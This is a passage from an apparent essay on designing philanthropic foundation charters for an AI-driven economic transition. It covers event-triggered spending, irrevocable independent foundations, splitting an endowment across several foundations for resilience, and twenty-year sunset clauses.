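A charter could tie spending to stated events, raising the payout if, for example, wages fall or an election is suspended. The Robina Foundation in Minneapolis used a simple version for its own closure. It set 2025 as its final date but allowed an earlier one if its board found programmes that deserved the remaining money, according to Loh and Buteau. In 2016 it made large grants to sustain work it had supported for years, which meant it could close as early as 2020.

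Events in the wider world are harder to define. A charter that released half of an endowment when American workers' share of business income fell below 53% would have released it in the second quarter of 2026, when AI had displaced relatively few workers. Founders also make drafting mistakes. One donor in Ostrower's study ordered his foundation to close but wrote a spending formula that prevented it from running down its assets, so it would have had to give everything away on a single day. A safer charter would have the event trigger a public meeting and a written decision on whether to spend more. That would let the board disregard a false alarm without letting it quietly ignore a real one.

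In their podcast for Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson worry that donors who save for a long time may come to want different things. They suggest that donors could bind their future selves by irrevocably handing control of the money to independent foundations governed by their own constitutions. This would also remove the pressure that unpaid pledges put on trustees.

The constitution would still need someone to interpret it, and it could become as obsolete as Mullanphy's fund for wagon travellers. It would probably work best if it fixed the broad purpose and forbade a few things, such as appointing directors from the companies that made the founder rich, and left the rest to the trustees.

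Using several foundations would improve the odds that at least one remained sound. If each had a 30% chance of remaining sound, and the chances were independent, four foundations would give about a 76% chance that at least one did. The average amount of money held by sound foundations would be the same as with a single foundation, but people trying to challenge a powerful government would be much more likely to find one willing to help. A common cause, such as a crash in AI shares or a confiscatory law, could still ruin all four, so the benefit depends on their holding different investments and, if possible, being based in different countries.

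A donor can combine these designs. With $10 billion, for example, a donor could create four independent foundations, have them spend most of the money in the first eight years, and guarantee that each lasts twenty years. After that, each would close unless outsiders renewed it. People in 2046 would decide whether they still needed a counterweight, knowing how the transition had gone. Early staff would have nearly as much reason to build something good as they would in a permanent institution.
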